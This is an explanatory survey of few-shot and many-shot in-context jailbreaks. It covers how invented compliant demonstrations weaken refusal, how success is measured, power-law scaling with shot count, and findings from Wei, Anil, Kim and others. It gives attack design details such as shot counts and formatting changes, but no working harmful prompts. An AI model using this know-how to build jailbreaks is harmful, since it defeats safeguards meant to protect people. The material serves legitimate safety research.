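# Few-shot and many-shot in-context attacks on language models

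## What an in-context attack is and how its success is measured

An in-context attack is an attempt to make a safety-trained language model comply with a harmful request by first showing it invented examples of compliance. The attacker writes a prompt that looks like a conversation in which a user makes requests the model should refuse and an assistant answers each one. The prompt ends with the target request, the one the attacker wants answered. Because a language model works by continuing text, it may follow the pattern and answer this request too. Each pair of request and invented answer is called a demonstration, or shot, and the shot count is the number of demonstrations before the target request. In-context attacks are a type of jailbreak, the usual name for a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

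In-context attacks have worked on models from several developers. Researchers still disagree about whether safety training fails at a particular number of shots, and about what in the prompt makes the attacks succeed.

### In-context learning

Language models pick up patterns from their prompts, and users usually want them to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a list of English words, each followed by its French equivalent: the sea and *la mer*, oysters and *huître*, the window and *la fenêtre*. The list ends with "cheese", and a capable model fills in *fromage*. The prompt never mentions French or translation, so the model has to pick up the task from the pairs.

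This is in-context learning. Unlike ordinary training, it doesn't change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so its effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it formally. The prompt contains $k$ pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k)$ and then a new input $x_{\text{new}}$, and the model predicts $y_{\text{new}}$ as if it had learned a function $f$ with $f(x_i) = y_i$.

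In-context learning may not involve any learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, defines the term to cover both acquiring a new task from the examples and only recognising a task met in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, stresses that the definition includes both. With the French list, the model is surely recognising the task. In-context attacks probably also rely mostly on recognition, since the demonstrations need not contain the information sought in the target request. They change which of its possible answers the model gives.

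### Refusal, and what the demonstrations do to it

After its first round of training, a language model predicts text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers then add that tendency, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on conversations in which the assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores them. Harmful answers get low scores, so training makes them less likely.

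Less likely does not mean impossible. Wei and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of two sources of text,

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1 - \lambda) P_S,$$

where $P_H$ produces harmful answers, $P_S$ produces safe ones, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the harmful source. Safety training pushes $\lambda$ down. They think it unrealistic to push it all the way to zero, because language is complicated and the training text contains toxic material. Nobody has shown that a real model divides so neatly in two, and Wei and colleagues offer the mixture as a hypothetical framework. It does capture the point that matters here, which is that a model that refuses can still have the harmful answer in its repertoire.

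An in-context attack uses in-context learning to counteract this training. The model has learned to decline requests like the target when they appear alone. After a long run of compliant answers, the same ability that produced *fromage* makes the model more likely to continue the pattern and comply. The demonstrations need not concern the same subject as the target, as Wei and colleagues note, because the pattern lies in how the assistant behaves. A developer cannot simply switch off in-context learning, since much of a model's usefulness depends on it.

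Whether an attack succeeds depends on the prompt and the model. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a public summary of the company's research, reports that the model still refused after a handful of invented exchanges but complied after a very large number (the tests went up to 256). Wei and colleagues had already jailbroken some models with ten to twenty exchanges, so a handful is not always harmless.

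### From few-shot to many-shot

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, May 2023) used the earliest label for the attack, "few-shot hacking", in a taxonomy of jailbreaks. It meant something narrower than the later attack. The paper's example was a list of sentences with positive and negative sentiment labels swapped, meant to make the model mislabel the next sentence. The example did not show an assistant complying with a dangerous request. Wei and colleagues introduced that form in October 2023 and named it the In-Context Attack.

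The size of the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once, limited their experiments. Three of their four main test models had windows of 4,096 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Those windows held at most fifteen demonstrations, and Meta's Llama 2 could fit only ten because its standing instructions took up so much room. Only GPT-4 could fit twenty.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that context windows grew during 2023 from roughly 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, the length of several novels. Hundreds of demonstrations could now fit into one prompt, and Anil and colleagues tested what happened when an attacker included that many. The plain version of the attack required API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

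Anil and colleagues chose the phrase "many-shot" because "few-shot" had come to suggest a short prompt. For GPT-3, however, "few-shot" meant as many demonstrations as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100, and *Structured Prompting* (2022) gives a similar range, 5 to 100, for windows of about 2,000 tokens. A prompt with 80 examples, which was few-shot in 2020, would be called many-shot today. In current usage, a few-shot attack has roughly one to a dozen demonstrations and a many-shot attack has dozens to hundreds. No agreed number separates them, so the twenty demonstrations that Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 could go under either name.

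### Attack success rate

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of target requests for which a judge classifies the model's answer as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. The measure is easy to understand and close to what developers worry about, but it is less reliable than it appears as a percentage.

An attack's measured success rate can depend on the number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice of counting a request as a success if any one of several answers is judged harmful. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful answer in $K$ tries is then $1 - (1 - 0.01)^K$, or about 60% for 90 tries, even though the attack is no stronger.

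The choice of judge affects the measured success rate at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with three judges. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A classifier trained on human preferences assigns each answer a risk score. The third judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, checks whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. An attack that translates the request scored 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under Qwen3. Much of the gap comes from answers that only translate the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 answers from one model and found that 31 did this.

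Among the eight was an in-context attack with twenty demonstrations. Here are the success rates on Vicuna, an open model with light safety training, next to the rates for the same 50 requests with no attack at all:

| Judge | Twenty demonstrations | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 40% | 30% |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 44% | 24% |

The right-hand column matters as much as the left because Vicuna answered many of these requests without the attack. The attack added ten percentage points, none or twenty, depending on the judge, and with 50 requests, ten points is five answers. The figures are also an unreliable test of the attack because Nguyen and colleagues ran Vicuna with a window of 2,048 tokens, half of what Wei and colleagues filled with fifteen demonstrations, so it is doubtful that all twenty demonstrations reached the model.

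The main studies of in-context attacks took more care over their judges. On one of their two benchmarks, Wei and colleagues combined a phrase list with a trained judging model and had people settle disagreements between the two. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it classify the answers; it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, used GPT-4o and reported that it was more than 96% accurate. Even with an error rate of 2%, a true success rate of 1% is hard to tell from zero. Automatic judges can also fail in ways that average accuracy hides. Rao and colleagues used both simple programmed checks and GPT-4 to judge whether a model had kept to its task. The two methods agreed on only about 61% of some 33,700 outputs, and the attack text occasionally fooled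 GPT-4 itself.

### Negative log-likelihood

The other measure does without a judge. The researcher takes a particular harmful answer, written in advance, and computes the probability that the model would produce it after the prompt. With $n$ demonstrations $(q_1, a_1), \ldots, (q_n, a_n)$, a target request $q^*$ and a harmful answer $a^*$, the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*),$$

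which Anil and colleagues average over many requests and many sets of demonstrations. Lower values mean that the attack is closer to working. A probability of one in a million gives 13.8, one in ten thousand gives 9.2, and one in two gives 0.7.

When harmful answers are rare, the negative log-likelihood shows changes that the success rate misses. If an attack raises the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the answer becomes a hundred times more likely, but a test on 500 requests would almost certainly record a success rate of zero both before and after. Researchers can also extend the curve of negative log-likelihood against the number of demonstrations. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) does this to estimate how a model would respond to more demonstrations than its context window can hold.

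Whether a model appears to have a breaking point can depend on how success is measured. In an invented example, the harmful answer is a single word, and each fourfold increase in the number of shots halves its negative log-likelihood, from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.63. That curve has no sudden change. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.005%, 0.7%, 8%, 29% and 53%, so a chart of success rates would seem to show a model that resists the attack at the first two shot counts and then starts to fail.

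The measure covers only one particular answer, so it doesn't count compliance that is worded differently. It also adds up the values of all the tokens, so the total for a long answer can run into the hundreds even when the model is quite willing to comply, and only the change from one shot count to the next means much. Part of that change may be unrelated to refusal. In most of their runs, Anil and colleagues drew the target answer from the same collection as the demonstrations, and a model that merely picked up the collection's style would also find the answer more probable. They could not include Google DeepMind's models in this comparison because the probabilities were not available for those models.

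### Shot count and context length

Adding a demonstration raises both the shot count and the context length, which is the number of tokens in the prompt regardless of their content. At 250 tokens each, 8 demonstrations take up 2,000 tokens and 256 take up 64,000. An experiment that only adds demonstrations therefore cannot show whether the model responds to more evidence of compliance or to a longer prompt.

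To separate the effect of shot count from that of context length, Kim and colleagues filled the same 128,000-token window with 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations, or roughly 1,000, 250 and 60 tokens each. The separation is not perfect, because the demonstrations also differ in length, and an answer of a few dozen tokens may be weaker evidence of compliance than one that fills a page.

### Attention, and four explanations

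Some explanations of the attack rely on attention, the step by which a transformer (the design behind most current language models) moves information between tokens. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal encoding, and revises that encoding layer by layer. At each layer it scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from each token according to its weight. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own way of scoring. Because the weights add up to one, a longer prompt divides the same total among more tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, a safety instruction of 20 tokens would receive 1% of it in a prompt of 2,000 tokens and about 0.03% in one of 64,000. Real heads spread it unevenly, so a token with a high score can keep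 a large share even in a very long prompt.

There are four competing accounts of in-context attacks. Anil and colleagues hold that every demonstration adds to the effect along a smooth curve. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a few strong demonstrations are enough. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) partly supports this view, reporting that success rises with the strength of the demonstrations as well as their number. Kim and colleagues hold that the length of the prompt accounts for most of the effect, whatever the prompt contains. The fourth account, the attention-dilution hypothesis, is that safety-relevant tokens receive a smaller share of the model's attention as the prompt grows, which could also explain why length would matter.

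## Every demonstration adds to the effect along a smooth curve

Anil and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in research announced by Anthropic in April 2024 and presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They argue that each added demonstration makes the harmful answer a little more probable, with no threshold at which the model suddenly gives in. The gains shrink in a regular way, and one short formula describes the curve from a handful of demonstrations up to hundreds. On this account, a model that still refuses after five demonstrations is already somewhat more likely to comply than it was with none.

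The measurements come from Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the shot counts below don't show how many demonstrations a current model withstands. The shape of the curve is more likely to carry over, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* found it again on Llama 3.1 8B, a later open model.

### The tests

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of undesirable behaviour, mostly on Claude 2.0. For malicious requests, they collected about 10,000 questions that AI companies' usage policies forbid models to answer. For personality, they used yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, with demonstrations in which the assistant claims the trait. For insults, they took 568 ordinary questions about subjects such as opera and guitars and wrote demonstrations in which the assistant insults the user instead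 of helping.

They recorded both the attack success rate and the negative log-likelihood. To compare shot counts fairly, they kept the final requests the same and added demonstrations to the front of each prompt, so a 64-demonstration prompt was the 32-demonstration prompt with 32 more before it. For the negative log-likelihood, they saved work by taking a value at every answer in one long prompt, since the hundredth answer, for example, comes after ninety-nine demonstrations.

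Both procedures make neighbouring points on a curve share most of their text. This removes noise but introduces some bias, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the smoothness therefore comes from the design, and the curves would look more ragged if each shot count used freshly drawn prompts.

### Success rates by task and model

Anil and colleagues sum up the Claude 2.0 results by reporting that the attack fails completely with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. Their detailed success rates for the malicious requests, in per cent, are less clear-cut:

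| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

All the unrounded figures are multiples of 1/256, so 0.4% probably represents one answer, and the top two rows are within the judge's margin of error. "Consistently" overstates the result in the bottom row, since Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful answer to about six in ten of the violent or hateful requests. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, which holds for three of the four categories, but discrimination rose by only three points between 128 and 205 demonstrations.

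Insults took far fewer demonstrations. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations, though it needed 256 to pass 90%. So few may have been enough because the user's question in these tests is harmless and contains nothing that would prompt a refusal. Since the model failed at about 8 demonstrations or at more than 100 depending on the behaviour, no single shot count describes when it fails.

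The comparison between developers used the personality questions because they are short enough to include even Llama 2, which has a small context window. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models claim psychopathic traits almost every time. This result covers the most models, but it is also the least serious, because a one-word answer about itself gives an attacker nothing to use, and a model that answered at random would agree with half of the questions anyway.

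In what Anil and colleagues call an unofficial replication, a separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. On the 200 standard requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, the attack with 128 demonstrations succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0. The best earlier attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on the same model succeeded 2% of the time. The success rate again rose with the number of demonstrations. The replication makes it less likely that the original result came from a programming error or an unusual set of questions, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same research group ran it on the same model.

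### The power law

Success rates near zero carry little information, so Anil and colleagues built their case on the negative log-likelihood. They found that it follows

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n\ \text{demonstrations})\right] = C\,n^{-a} + K.$$

The left side is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, averaged over many requests (the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average). The shot count is $n$, and the curve starts at $C + K$ with one demonstration, because $n^{-a}$ is then 1. Each doubling of the shot count divides the first term by $2^a$, so a larger $a$ makes the curve fall faster. The constant $K$ is a floor that the curve approaches as demonstrations accumulate. If $K$ is zero, the harmful answer eventually becomes almost certain, but if $K$ is positive, the answer's probability levels off at $e^{-K}$, which is 50% for $K = 0.69$.

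Relationships of this form are called power laws. When $K = 0$, taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log(\text{NLL}) = \log C - a \log n$, where NLL is the negative log-likelihood. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line with slope $-a$ and height $\log C$ at $n = 1$. Researchers call this height the intercept. Anil and colleagues also treat it as a measure of how the model behaves with no demonstrations, but this is only loosely right because the formula gives infinity at $n = 0$. In an appendix, they propose a modified formula that stays finite there.

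The invented example from the previous section, a one-word answer whose negative log-likelihood halves with every fourfold increase in shots, follows this law with $C = 20$, $a = 0.5$ and $K = 0$:

| Demonstrations ($n$) | $20\,n^{-0.5}$ | Probability of the answer | Expected successes in 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.01 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.7% | 1 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 8% | 16 |
| 256 | 1.25 | 29% | 57 |

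Going from 4 to 16 demonstrations made the answer about 150 times more probable, a larger increase than at any later step. Going from 64 to 256 made it only three and a half times more probable, but this step would look like a threshold on a chart of success rates because the probability was by then large enough for the change to be visible.

The point where such a chart seems to bend also depends on the scale of its horizontal axis, even when the model's behaviour is the same. For $K = 0$ the probability is $P = e^{-Cn^{-a}}$. If the axis gives equal space to each doubling of the shot count, as in the charts of Anil and colleagues, the curve is steepest where $Cn^{-a} = 1$, at a probability of 37%, whatever the values of $C$ and $a$. In the example, this happens at 400 demonstrations. If the axis is evenly spaced instead, the same curve is steepest where $Cn^{-a} = (a+1)/a$, which here means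 44 demonstrations, about a ninth as many, and a probability of 5%.

The measured success rates show some of this regularity. For deception, minus the logarithm of the success rate is 4.4 at 8 demonstrations, then 2.8, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.67 at 16, 32, 64 and 128. Each doubling cuts it to between 59% and 67% of its previous value, roughly what an exponent of 0.7 would produce, even though the success rate itself seems to rise suddenly from almost zero to 51%. Discrimination is less regular, because the three doublings between 16 and 128 demonstrations cut the value to 64%, 44% and 40% of the previous one, so the decline speeds up. Chance could account for some of that, since there were so few successes at the low demonstration counts.

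### The shot count that a given probability requires

Anil and colleagues recommend the law as a way to forecast how long a prompt an attack would need. If the harmful answer is to have probability $p$, its negative log-likelihood must come down to $\ln(1/p)$. Setting $\ln(1/p) = Cn^{-a} + K$ and solving for the shot count gives

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{\ln(1/p) - K}\right)^{1/a}.$$

The formula has an answer only while $\ln(1/p)$ is larger than $K$. Below that, no number of demonstrations is enough. With $K = 0$, three choices of the other two parameters give very different counts:

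| Target probability | $C = 20$, $a = 0.5$ | $C = 40$, $a = 0.5$ | $C = 20$, $a = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 75 | 356 |
| 10% | 75 | 302 | 5,692 |
| 50% | 833 | 3,330 | about 690,000 |

Doubling $C$ multiplies the required count by $2^{1/a}$, which is 4 in every row because $1/a$ is 2 here. At an exponent of 0.1, it would multiply the count by 1,024. Halving the exponent has a larger effect, which grows with the target, because it squares the required count. It turns 19 demonstrations into 356 and 833 into nearly 700,000. For this reason, Anil and colleagues judge a safety measure chiefly by whether it lowers the exponent. A measure that only raises the intercept increases the required count by a fixed factor, and an attacker with a longer context window can supply the extra demonstrations.

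These counts are exact for the invented example but not for a real model, because the published law describes an average of logarithms. Suppose that after some number of demonstrations a model has a 90% chance of answering one request and a 0.005% chance of answering another. The negative log-likelihoods are 0.1 and 9.9, which average 5. Converting 5 back to a probability gives 0.7%, but the actual average probability is 45%. The average probability can never be lower than the one computed from the average logarithm, so a forecast made this way will tend to overstate the number of demonstrations an attacker needs.

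The gap is much larger for long answers. The measured values for the malicious requests are in the hundreds, and a value of 400 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-174}$. Yet Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of these requests after 64 demonstrations. To find out when the attack starts to work on such tasks, a researcher has to sample answers and judge them. The conversion comes closest to working for the yes-or-no personality questions, because the harmful answer is a single word.

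### What changes the intercept and what changes the exponent

Once a few parameters describe a curve, researchers can test which of them a change to the model or the prompt affects. Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, which they label only from "tiny" to "huge". The larger models tended to have larger exponents, so each doubling of the number of demonstrations affected them more. With $C = 20$ and a target of 10%, raising the exponent from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces the number of demonstrations required from 222 to 75. Anil and colleagues found the trend worrying because the most capable models would also be the easiest to attack in this way.

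An appendix to the same work reports exceptions to this pattern in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one exponent fit models of every size, and size changed only the floor of the curve. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. Whether size changes the exponent therefore seems to depend on the task, and the greater vulnerability of larger models is a tendency in particular model families and tests.

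Formatting had the opposite effect, shifting the intercept substantially in the attacker's favour while hardly changing the exponent. Anil and colleagues tested this in the insult test by changing the labels that mark who is speaking and keeping the content the same. They suggest that the changed prompts looked unlike the conversations used in safety training, so the training had less effect at first. They also found that, within a few exchanges, the model's internal encoding of unfamiliar labels came to resemble that of the usual ones. If the model works out the roles that quickly, it makes sense that formatting affects where the curve starts but has little effect on how fast it falls.

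### The comparison with harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues propose that the attack works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. They tested this on six standard sets of questions unrelated to safety, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense reasoning. In each set, the negative log-likelihood of the target answer fell along a power law as the number of demonstrations increased.

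If the proposal is right, there is no special weakness to repair, because a model that learns from examples would also learn compliance from them. In Anthropic's public summary, Anil and colleagues add that the proposal would explain the effect of model size, since larger models tend to be better at in-context learning. They also show that simplified models of attention produce power laws, which makes the proposal at least plausible.

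A shared curve shape is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because power laws are so common in the study of language models that two quantities would often both follow one by coincidence. For example, performance improves along a power law with more training data and with more parameters, and nobody infers that those improvements have one cause. Anil and colleagues claim only "some evidence" for a link.

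The comparison also used a different model for each set of tasks. The harmless tasks ran on the base model for Anthropic's Claude 2.0, before any safety training, and the harmful ones ran on the finished model. The base model's curve shows how fast it picks up a task from examples, whereas the finished model's curve must also reflect the weakening of refusal. Running both sets on the same model would have been a fairer test.

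Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, came closer to doing that. They ran harmful and harmless tasks on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, and fitted the power law alongside three rival curves, one of them derived from the theory of rational belief updating. Most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. A model that weighs evidence like an ideal reasoner and one that works differently could therefore produce curves too similar to tell apart. Arora and colleagues draw this conclusion about their own theory and do not claim that language models reason that way.

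Their results also raise a doubt about how similar the harmful and harmless curves are. Arora and colleagues measured the typical distance between the fitted power law and the data, as a fraction of the average probability. This error was about 3% to 13%, depending on the model, on CREAK, a set of true-or-false statements that Anil and colleagues had also used, and 20% to 123% on harmful requests. Part of the difference is an artefact, because harmful answers are rarer and dividing by a small average inflates the error. But a curve that misses by more than the average value does not describe the data well, so the resemblance that Anil and colleagues saw on Claude 2.0 does not hold equally on every model.

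Intervening in the model would give better evidence for a common mechanism. The case would be strong if disabling the components that do in-context learning on harmless tasks also stopped the attack. The curves alone don't settle the question, and the proposal rests mainly on its plausibility, since it would be odd for a model to use one mechanism to continue a list of translations and an unrelated one to continue a pattern of compliance.

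### The range of shot counts behind the fit

Anil and colleagues claim the law holds "up to hundreds of shots". Their widest sweeps span two orders of magnitude, from one or two demonstrations to about 200, but their curves for the malicious requests end at around 64, and the comparison of formats covers only a few dozen. The evidence for the law is also weaker at the low end than at the high end, because the points for the personality questions settled onto a straight line only "with enough shots".

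The strength of the evidence for a power law also depends on how far the negative log-likelihood falls. On the personality questions it falls by several orders of magnitude, and a straight line across that range is an impressive result. On the malicious requests, which developers most want to know about, it falls from under 560 to around 400. Almost any gently declining curve looks straight over so small a drop, so those data are consistent with a power law but give little reason to prefer one.

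A fit over a limited range leaves the eventual outcome uncertain. A second law with $C = 20.7$, $a = 0.562$ and $K = 0.5$ agrees with the worked example at 4 demonstrations and again at 64. At 16, the worked example gives a probability of 0.7% and the second law gives 0.8%, a difference that no experiment of ordinary size would detect. At 256 they give 29% and 24%. At 4,096 they give 73% and 50%, and from there the first climbs towards certainty while the second can never pass 61%. Whether enough demonstrations always defeat safety training depends on $K$, the parameter that data from short prompts determine least well. Anil and colleagues report no error bars, explaining that they had limited computing power and preferred to show one trend on many datasets rather than measure a single dataset precisely. That is a reasonable choice for establishing that success rises steadily, but without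 error bars readers can't judge how firmly the data rule out a positive $K$.

The sweeps also don't separate the effect of more demonstrations from the effect of more text. If the longest prompts held 205 demonstrations in 70,000 tokens, each took up about 340 tokens. With context length $L = 340n$, $Cn^{-a}$ becomes $(C \cdot 340^a)\,L^{-a}$, a power law with the same exponent and a different intercept. The measurements therefore fit equally well with the claim that length causes the effect. The results on harmless tasks are some evidence against this, because there is no obvious reason why a longer prompt alone should make a model better at trivia. But longer prompts could also weaken refusal, which would add to the effect on harmful requests without affecting trivia.

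Finally, the formula treats demonstrations as interchangeable. Anil and colleagues averaged over prompts with randomly drawn examples, so $n$ counts typical demonstrations, and a curve of averages would look smooth even if a few examples produced most of the effect. One of their results suggests that demonstrations differ a great deal, since examples that were all about discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 comply with requests about deception.

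## A few demonstrations can be enough

If demonstrations vary greatly in strength, a few strong ones might be as effective as hundreds of ordinary ones. Claude 2.0 resisted 5 demonstrations, but that result covers only one model and one set of examples. When Wei and colleagues gave 5 demonstrations to Vicuna and Qwen, both models complied with more than 40% of requests.

### The first few-shot attacks

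Wei and colleagues tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. For the demonstrations, they picked 20 requests at random from AdvBench, a benchmark of about 500 harmful requests, and paired them with harmful answers. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results. The table gives the success rates in per cent, first on AdvBench and then on HarmBench. A dash means the prompt would not fit in the context window.

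| Demonstrations | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 19 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 11 |
| 1 | 8 / 24 | 0 / 19 | 1 / 10 | 0 / 11 |
| 5 | 45 / 59 | 12 / 38 | 43 / 43 | 1 / 12 |
| 10 | 87 / 60 | 58 / 50 | 50 / 46 | 46 / 32 |
| 15 | 89 / 62 | – | 55 / 53 | 79 / 55 |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81 / 65 |

GPT-4 on AdvBench comes closest to showing a threshold, with a success rate of almost zero after five demonstrations and 46% after ten. On HarmBench, where GPT-4 already complied with 11% of requests without any attack, the rate rose more gradually after five demonstrations. For Vicuna and Qwen, much of the increase came within the first five demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed for a 50% success rate therefore ranges from under 5 to about 15, depending on the model and the benchmark.

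The AdvBench figures may overstate the attack's effectiveness, because the demonstrations came from the same benchmark as the test requests. With ten or more demonstrations, the attack's success rates on GPT-4 are 14 to 24 percentage points higher on AdvBench than on HarmBench. Even on HarmBench, though, the attack compares well with others. With as many demonstrations as would fit, it averaged 60% on five open models. The best rival averaged 59%, and it needs access to a model's parameters and a long computation for each request. Wei and colleagues took the rivals' figures from HarmBench's published results rather than rerunning those attacks.

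In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of demonstrations further by optimising the prompt. They reported success rates above 80% on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with roughly four to eight demonstrations.

Zheng and colleagues' first trials, which used plain demonstrations, cast doubt on the Llama 2 column above. Their success rates on the 7B chat model stayed near zero, and they describe this as consistent with Wei and colleagues' findings. Yet the table gives 58% at ten demonstrations. The table comes from a revision that cites work from 2024, so Zheng and colleagues may have read an earlier version with different results. They may also have used fewer demonstrations. The Llama 2 figures are the least secure in the table until somebody repeats the test under matched conditions.

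### Why so few could suffice

Wei and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect that a few demonstrations are enough. They start from their mixture of a harmful source of text, with weight $\lambda$, and a safe one, and make three assumptions. First, each request has the same probability under both sources, so only the answers are evidence of which source produced the text. Second, under either source, the answer to a request doesn't depend on the earlier conversation. Third, a harmful answer is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable under the harmful source as under the safe one, for some positive number $\Delta$.

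Each demonstration then multiplies the ratio between the two sources by at least $e^{\Delta}$, and $n$ demonstrations multiply it by at least $e^{n\Delta}$. On a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1, the model's answers come within a margin $\epsilon$ of the harmful source's answers once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\left(2/(\lambda\epsilon)\right)}{\Delta}.$$

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the weight $\lambda$ only through its logarithm. With a margin of 0.1 and $\Delta = 0.5$, 20 demonstrations suffice if $\lambda$ is one in a thousand, and 34 suffice if it is one in a million. So if safety training makes the harmful source a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only 14 more demonstrations.

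This shows that the count grows slowly as $\lambda$ shrinks, but the count can still be large. With $\Delta = 0.05$, the first of those figures becomes about 200, which is a many-shot attack. Wei and colleagues don't estimate $\Delta$ for any real language model, so the theorem is equally consistent with Claude 2.0's resistance to 5 demonstrations and Vicuna's failure.

The assumption about earlier conversation is also doubtful. After nine harmful answers in a row, a tenth is likely even from a source of text that would rarely begin with one. The tenth demonstration would then do little to distinguish the two sources, and less than the first did.

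### A sweep on newer models

A preprint from September 2026, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, reports a sweep from 0 to 12 demonstrations on seven more recent models, all of which accept images as well as text. Its authors, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL, the open model Kimi-VL, and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are the success rates for text attacks, in per cent:

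| Demonstrations | Qwen3-VL 2B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-VL 30B | Kimi-VL | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 52.0 | 46.2 | 43.5 | 40.6 | 43.5 | 29.2 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 63.8 | 57.6 | 53.1 | 49.3 | 50.2 | 35.7 | 40.1 |
| 12 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 61.7 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

Each figure is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of one to three points. Compliance rose gradually in every model, increasing at every step. Larger Qwen models started from lower rates, but twelve demonstrations raised the rates of the 8B and 30B versions more than those of the two smaller ones. Attacks with images worked slightly better than text attacks. On GPT-5.4, for instance, success rose from 15.8% to 52.2% with images and from 21.1% to 53.4% with images and text combined.

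Zhang and colleagues also spread 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations over the turns of a conversation. With text, GPT-5.4's success rates were 12.0%, 15.1%, 26.0% and 34.5%, and Qwen3-VL 8B's were 23.7%, 28.8%, 38.2% and 47.1%. These figures help fill a gap in the main sweep, which has no counts between 0 and 4. One demonstration seems to do very little, since GPT-5.4's 12.0% is barely above the 10.8% it reached with none in the single-turn test. Gemini's text rate, however, fell slightly from 36.3% at four demonstrations to 35.3% at eight, a difference well within the noise.

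The rates at zero demonstrations are high for safety-trained models, partly because Zhang and colleagues altered both the demonstrations and the target request to weaken refusal. The zero row therefore shows the effect of altering the request alone, and the rows below it show the combined effect of the alteration and the demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, changing only the strength of the alteration raised GPT-5.4's text rate from 35% to 52%, a bigger change than increasing the number of demonstrations from eight to twelve produced. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stronger demonstrations, but the altered target request could account for some or all of it.

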